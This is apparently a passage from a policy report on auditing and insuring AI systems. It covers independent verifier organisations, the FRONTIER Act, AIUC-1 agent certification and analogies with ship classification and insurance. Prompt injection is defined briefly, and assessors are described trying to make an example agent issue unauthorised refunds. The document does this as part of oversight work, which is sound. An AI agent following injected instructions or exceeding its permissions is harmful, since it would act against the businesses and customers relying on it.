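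Developers would reasonably object to this. A new IVO might need months to understand a company's systems, and each change would give another group of outsiders access to the company's secrets. With only two or three qualified IVOs, random assignment would also offer little variety. But a lottery between two verifiers is still better than letting the company under assessment choose, and a three-year term would leave enough time to learn the systems.

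Pooled fees also do not stop an assessor from hoping for a job at the developer, which can probably pay much more than the IVO. Cooling-off periods address this. In the United States, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company for a year after certain senior staff move from the audit team to the company's top finance jobs. The partner who leads an audit must also hand it over after five years. Similar rules for AI would have a drawback, because qualified assessors are scarce and a long ban on joining developers could discourage good researchers from becoming assessors. A one-year ban seems a reasonable start, at least for assessors who sign the reports.

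After Enron collapsed, Congress dealt with the wider problem in accounting by creating a public overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects audit firms and can punish them, but listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. An AI overseer could work the same way. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary the most important power, to order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which is similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

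The small number of developers makes spot checks easier. Six developers with two reports a year would produce 12 reports. If the Under Secretary had a different IVO repeat three of them, chosen at random, each report would have a 25% chance of being checked. If a check exposed leniency half the time, the overall chance of detection would rise to 12.5%, enough to deter an IVO with two clients in the table above but not an IVO with one. The bill allows such checks but does not require them, so an Under Secretary with a small staff or little interest could do none.

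Combining random assignment with repeat assessments would come closest to what worked in Gujarat and is probably the best option for the largest developers. Connecticut could test parts of this approach on ordinary AI products. The state could randomly assign verifiers to half the companies in its pilot, let the others choose their own, and have a separate team repeat some tests in both groups. With only a few dozen companies, the results would be uncertain but still better evidence about AI verifiers than anyone has now. AI Frontiers instead recommends compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own money on the assessment.

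### Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Fathom differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on outside assessment in mid-2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares them with the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Fathom promotes the IVO model, so its comparison is not neutral.

Anthropic's proposal addresses the payment problem most directly, with licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Under OpenAI's proposal, each developer would hire its own auditor and the government would advise.

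They also disagree about who decides what is safe enough. Anthropic would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, set the safety outcomes, while OpenAI would have it set only the audit method. Fathom prefers outcomes, and this seems right, because an auditor can follow an approved method and still have no basis for calling the result unsafe. OpenAI's approach would leave it mostly to the developer to decide what is safe enough, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

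OpenAI points out, however, that a model's capabilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget around it, so a verifier who tests the bare model may underestimate the finished product. If a government set outcomes without specifying which version of the system had to meet them, it would leave the developer a large loophole.

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expressed support for the FRONTIER Act's requirement of outside audits, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate. It supports only parts of the bill, and a company can favour compulsory audits and still want to choose the auditor.

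Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, where companies could earn legal clarity and easier access to insurance. Fathom says in a statement on the FRONTIER Act that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Although it has promoted a market in verifiers, it has not decided between a single IVO and a competitive market, and it concedes that competition suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one. The small number of developers (six) supports this view.

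## Insurance as a reason to be certified: AIUC-1 and AI agents

Shipowners keep their ships in class largely because an unclassed ship is hard to insure, finance or charter. Companies that sell AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, have had no comparable reason to get certified. The AIUC-1 certification is meant to give them one by helping certified companies buy insurance.

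### How insurance contracts require class

The insurer of a grain cargo may know nothing about the ship that will carry it. Many cargo policies therefore include the Institute Classification Clause, a standard text from the London insurance market. Under the 2001 version, the agreed premium applies only to cargo on ships classed by an IACS member, with an exception for some national coastal trade. A grain trader who uses any other ship must tell the insurer promptly and agree new terms. If the cargo is lost before they agree, the insurer may still pay, but only if the trader could have bought cover at a reasonable market rate.

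Hull policies insure the ship itself. Standard London terms require the owner to keep the ship in class with a society the insurer has accepted. If the society suspends or withdraws class, the insurance normally ends automatically, although a ship at sea stays insured until its next port.

If the bulk carrier in the earlier example misses its annual survey in July 2040 and loses class, its hull insurance ends at the next port at the latest. Grain traders have to renegotiate their own insurance before using the ship, and many will choose a different ship. The owner's bank may object too, because ship loans usually require both class and insurance. All this costs the owner far more than the survey would have.

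Shipowners also need protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, which pays for oil spills, collisions and injuries. Most of it comes from clubs, mutual insurers owned by the shipowners, and club rules normally require ships to be classed. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that nearly all major oil ports require P&I cover. When the United States and its allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

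### The submersible that nobody required to be classed

In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its American operator, OceanGate, had never had it classed. In a 2019 blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?*, OceanGate argued that approval of an innovative design could take years, and that explaining every innovation to outsiders before testing it would slow progress. It also said that operators' mistakes cause most accidents and that classification does little to prevent them.

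The complaint that classification is slow had some merit, since Lloyd's Register once took 17 years to write rules for iron ships. But designs that the rules do not cover can go through risk-based approval, and an outside check was more valuable for Titan because its carbon-fibre hull was unusual.

After an investigation, the US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the deaths were preventable. It named OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the primary contributing factors. It also blamed a toxic workplace culture, an ineffective process for whistleblowers, and inadequate American and international rules for submersibles and novel vessels. OceanGate could take paying passengers to the Titanic because nobody required its submersible to be classed. Most sellers of AI agents can similarly operate without certification today.

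### What AIUC-1 tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The company's founders include Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR who sits on METR's board. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover dangers specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

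Suppose a company called Pellbrook sells retailers an agent that answers their customers and can issue refunds of up to $200. AIUC uses a similar example in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Pellbrook would show that its agent can use only approved tools, that software enforces the refund limit, and that the agent's actions leave a record. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. An assessor would then try to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds, open restricted data or take decisions outside its job. Like OpenAI, AIUC thinks testing the underlying model alone is not enough.

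ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement does not give the number of failures. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that failed such tests once in every 140 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 417. That failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that gives out opening hours, but less so for one with access to medical records.

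Fin, a certified vendor, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and that testing takes place at least every three months. Testing is therefore much more frequent than a ship's annual survey, but an agent can change overnight. If Pellbrook passes on 1 March and switches to a different model on 10 March, retailers could use an untested version for nearly 12 weeks. In its submission, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after material changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. Enforcing the same rule for AIUC-1 certificate holders would largely close the gap. Zeltser also warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

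### Who does the testing

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while an accredited audit firm collects evidence about the company's controls and writes a report. Pellbrook would choose the firm. Schellman was the first such firm, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers these audits. LRQA, once part of Lloyd's Register, has joined as well. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November, after a provisional period in which it had to complete an audit under observation.

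AIUC has more roles than any certifier in the earlier sections:

| Task | Ship classification | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | Classification society | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Examines the ship, company or agent | The society's surveyor | Certifier | AIUC tests the agent; an audit firm checks the controls |
| Issues the certificate | Classification society | Certifier | AIUC |
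| Approves the examiners | Flag states, for legally required surveys | Accreditation body | AIUC |
| Sells the related insurance | Separate insurers | Nobody in particular | AIUC, with other insurers |

Zeltser compares this arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money.

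The strength of this answer depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose that certifying a careless vendor would bring AIUC $100,000 in income but add $400,000 to expected insurance claims. AIUC would lose money only if it bore more than a quarter of those claims. In the ElevenLabs announcement, Kvist says that "leading insurers" are offering the cover, which suggests that others carry at least part of the risk. Those insurers might stop working with AIUC if claims were high, but it could take years of claims to expose a lenient standard.

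According to Schellman, AIUC's team also assesses where an applicant falls short and helps it close the gaps before certification. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not give similar help, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers from consultancy. An insurer has a better reason to give advice, since it gains if the client has fewer accidents, but the organisation that gives the advice should not also decide who passes.

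In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established report in which an accountant examines a company's controls over areas such as data security. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai, whose firm Schellman audits against AIUC-1, considers it promising but warns that better methods do not make an assessor independent. Buyers get an outside standard for the SOC 2 part, which the AICPA governs, but AIUC-1 still rests on AIUC's authority.

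### Who holds it and what it covers

Holders of AIUC-1 certification include ElevenLabs, the automation company UiPath and the customer-service company Intercom. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have one of its own AI systems certified, and it also lists the legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable as holders. The accounting-software company BlackLine followed in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance includes AIUC-1 certification in its public registry, so a retailer could check Pellbrook's status much as an underwriter looks up a ship's class. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, and the vendor chooses which agent to certify. Pellbrook could have a simple question-answering agent certified and let retailers assume that the certificate also covered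 refunds.

ElevenLabs says it is the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The company's announcement does not mention the premium, the maximum payout, or whether cover would end if an agent failed a quarterly test. Marine hull clauses get much of their force from automatic termination. Without a similar term, a company could fail a test in June and remain insured until the policy expired.

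AIUC-1 is only one route to insurance. In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a policy developed by the start-up Armilla, according to March (2025) in *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond*. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 is that customers ask for it. For now, those customers probably influence certification more than insurers do.

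### Insurers that exclude AI

Most existing business policies do not mention AI, so they generally cover it by default, but insurers are preparing to change this. CSIS reports that by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation might be enough to exclude a claim.

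CSIS also reproduces an analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compared 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, insurers covered 13, partly covered nine and excluded 90. The count exaggerates the gap because it includes combinations nobody would expect insurers to cover, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. But some risks had no cover under any type of policy.

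Not every approved exclusion is in use. AIG, for example, has no current plans to apply the one it obtained. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that an insurer with an approved exclusion could withdraw cover at short notice. Other insurers cap AI-related payouts or require customers to disclose how they govern their AI. A disclosure requirement works a little like a class clause, because the insurer may refuse to pay a company with poor controls. A blanket exclusion gives Pellbrook no such reason to improve, because even the safest agent would be uninsured.

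Where cover does exist, its terms can be unclear. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that insurers and customers may disagree about whether a repeated AI error is one claim or many. If Pellbrook's agent misquoted a price to 4,000 shoppers and each lost $50, the losses would total $200,000. Under a policy with a $10,000 deductible per claim, the insurer would pay $190,000 if the errors counted as one claim and nothing if they counted as 4,000.

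### Whether insurers can make AI safer

Two of AIUC's founders expect insurers to make AI safer, as they have done with other technologies. Their paper *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) cites fire insurers who encouraged brick houses in Philadelphia, and car insurers whose crash ratings contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile. These are real successes, though better roads, medicine and laws also saved many drivers.

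Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions improve safety by more than the cover weakens it. Trout finds much less potential for a net reduction with small risks and product accidents, because customers already punish a seller whose product fails. The potential is greater for disasters that mainly hurt outsiders.

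This is awkward for AIUC, where Trout now works, because most of what AIUC-1 tests is ordinary product failure. The scheme does include controls on cyber misuse and catastrophic misuse in its "society" area, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in that area. The two kinds of harm also differ in other ways that matter to an insurer:

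| | Ordinary business harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An agent issues wrong refunds or leaks customer data | A model helps terrorists make a biological weapon |
| Loss data | Limited but growing | Almost none |
| Cover available | Specialist policies, up to about $25–50 million | Very little |
| Who would need the policy | Many companies, some with customers who demand it | A few developers, some able to insure themselves |

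For ordinary harm, the lack of data should be a temporary problem. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. The size of a claim is harder to predict. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

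Experience with cyber insurance is mixed. Trout points out that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and often insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication. CSIS counters that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to improve it. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings proved negligence. That reduced the insurer's liability but made another attack more likely. Trout, like the sceptics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, thinks insurance will not govern AI well without help from public policy.

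### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

AI Frontiers and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both call for a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which Bengio would model on nuclear power. The case for requiring insurance is strongest where a disaster could cost more than the developer owns. The developer would go bankrupt before fully compensating its victims, so without insurance it has too little financial reason to prevent the largest losses. Trout adds that competition pushes developers to release models quickly, and that young companies tend to underestimate the risk of rare disasters.

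Insurers may struggle to supply the cover. Insurance works well when losses are independent, but thousands of companies now rely on a few AI models, so one fault could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 30 claims in a year is less than one in a million. If they all come from a single fault in a shared model, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital.

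Developers already have trouble buying enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, about 3% of what the NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide in 2017. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurance companies that a firm owns to insure itself. Large technology companies already use them. A captive satisfies a requirement to hold a policy without giving any outsider a reason to check the developer's safety, so Trout would bar captives owned by a single developer from meeting the mandate.

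Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, as shipowners did with their P&I clubs. But P&I clubs can spread losses over thousands of ships, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage. Fair premiums would total $600 million a year, so the mutual would need nearly 17 years to save enough for one disaster. The chance of a disaster in that time is about 63%. The mutual would therefore need either a large sum from its members at the start or a government that agreed to pay losses above some limit.

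Nuclear power offers a precedent for the second option. Private insurers refused to cover the full risk, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added a federal backstop. Trout notes that insurers later estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 years of operation, which proved far more accurate than a government estimate of one in 20,000. This is encouraging evidence that insurers can price a risk with little data. But reactors stayed in one place under a federal regulator, and their designs changed much more slowly than AI models do.

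If insurers still refused to offer cover, a mandate would amount to a ban on frontier development. To avoid that, legislators could require insurers to offer cover through a joint company, which Trout suggests as a fallback. They would also need to make developers clearly liable for catastrophic harm, because a liability insurer would lose little from a disaster if no court would hold its customer responsible.

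Audits would still be needed if insurance were compulsory. Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell Cyber welcomed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for mandatory audits before release, because independent verification of risks would let insurers offer clearer and more robust cover (Sellers, *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*). CSIS wants governments to license IVOs for much the same reason. But an insurer could choose and pay the auditor itself, as the London underwriters did with the first ship surveyors, and it would lose money if the auditor was too lenient. Several insurers competing for six clients might still relax their requirements to win business. A single mutual or joint company would have less reason to do so, so it is the better choice for catastrophic risks, even without price competition.
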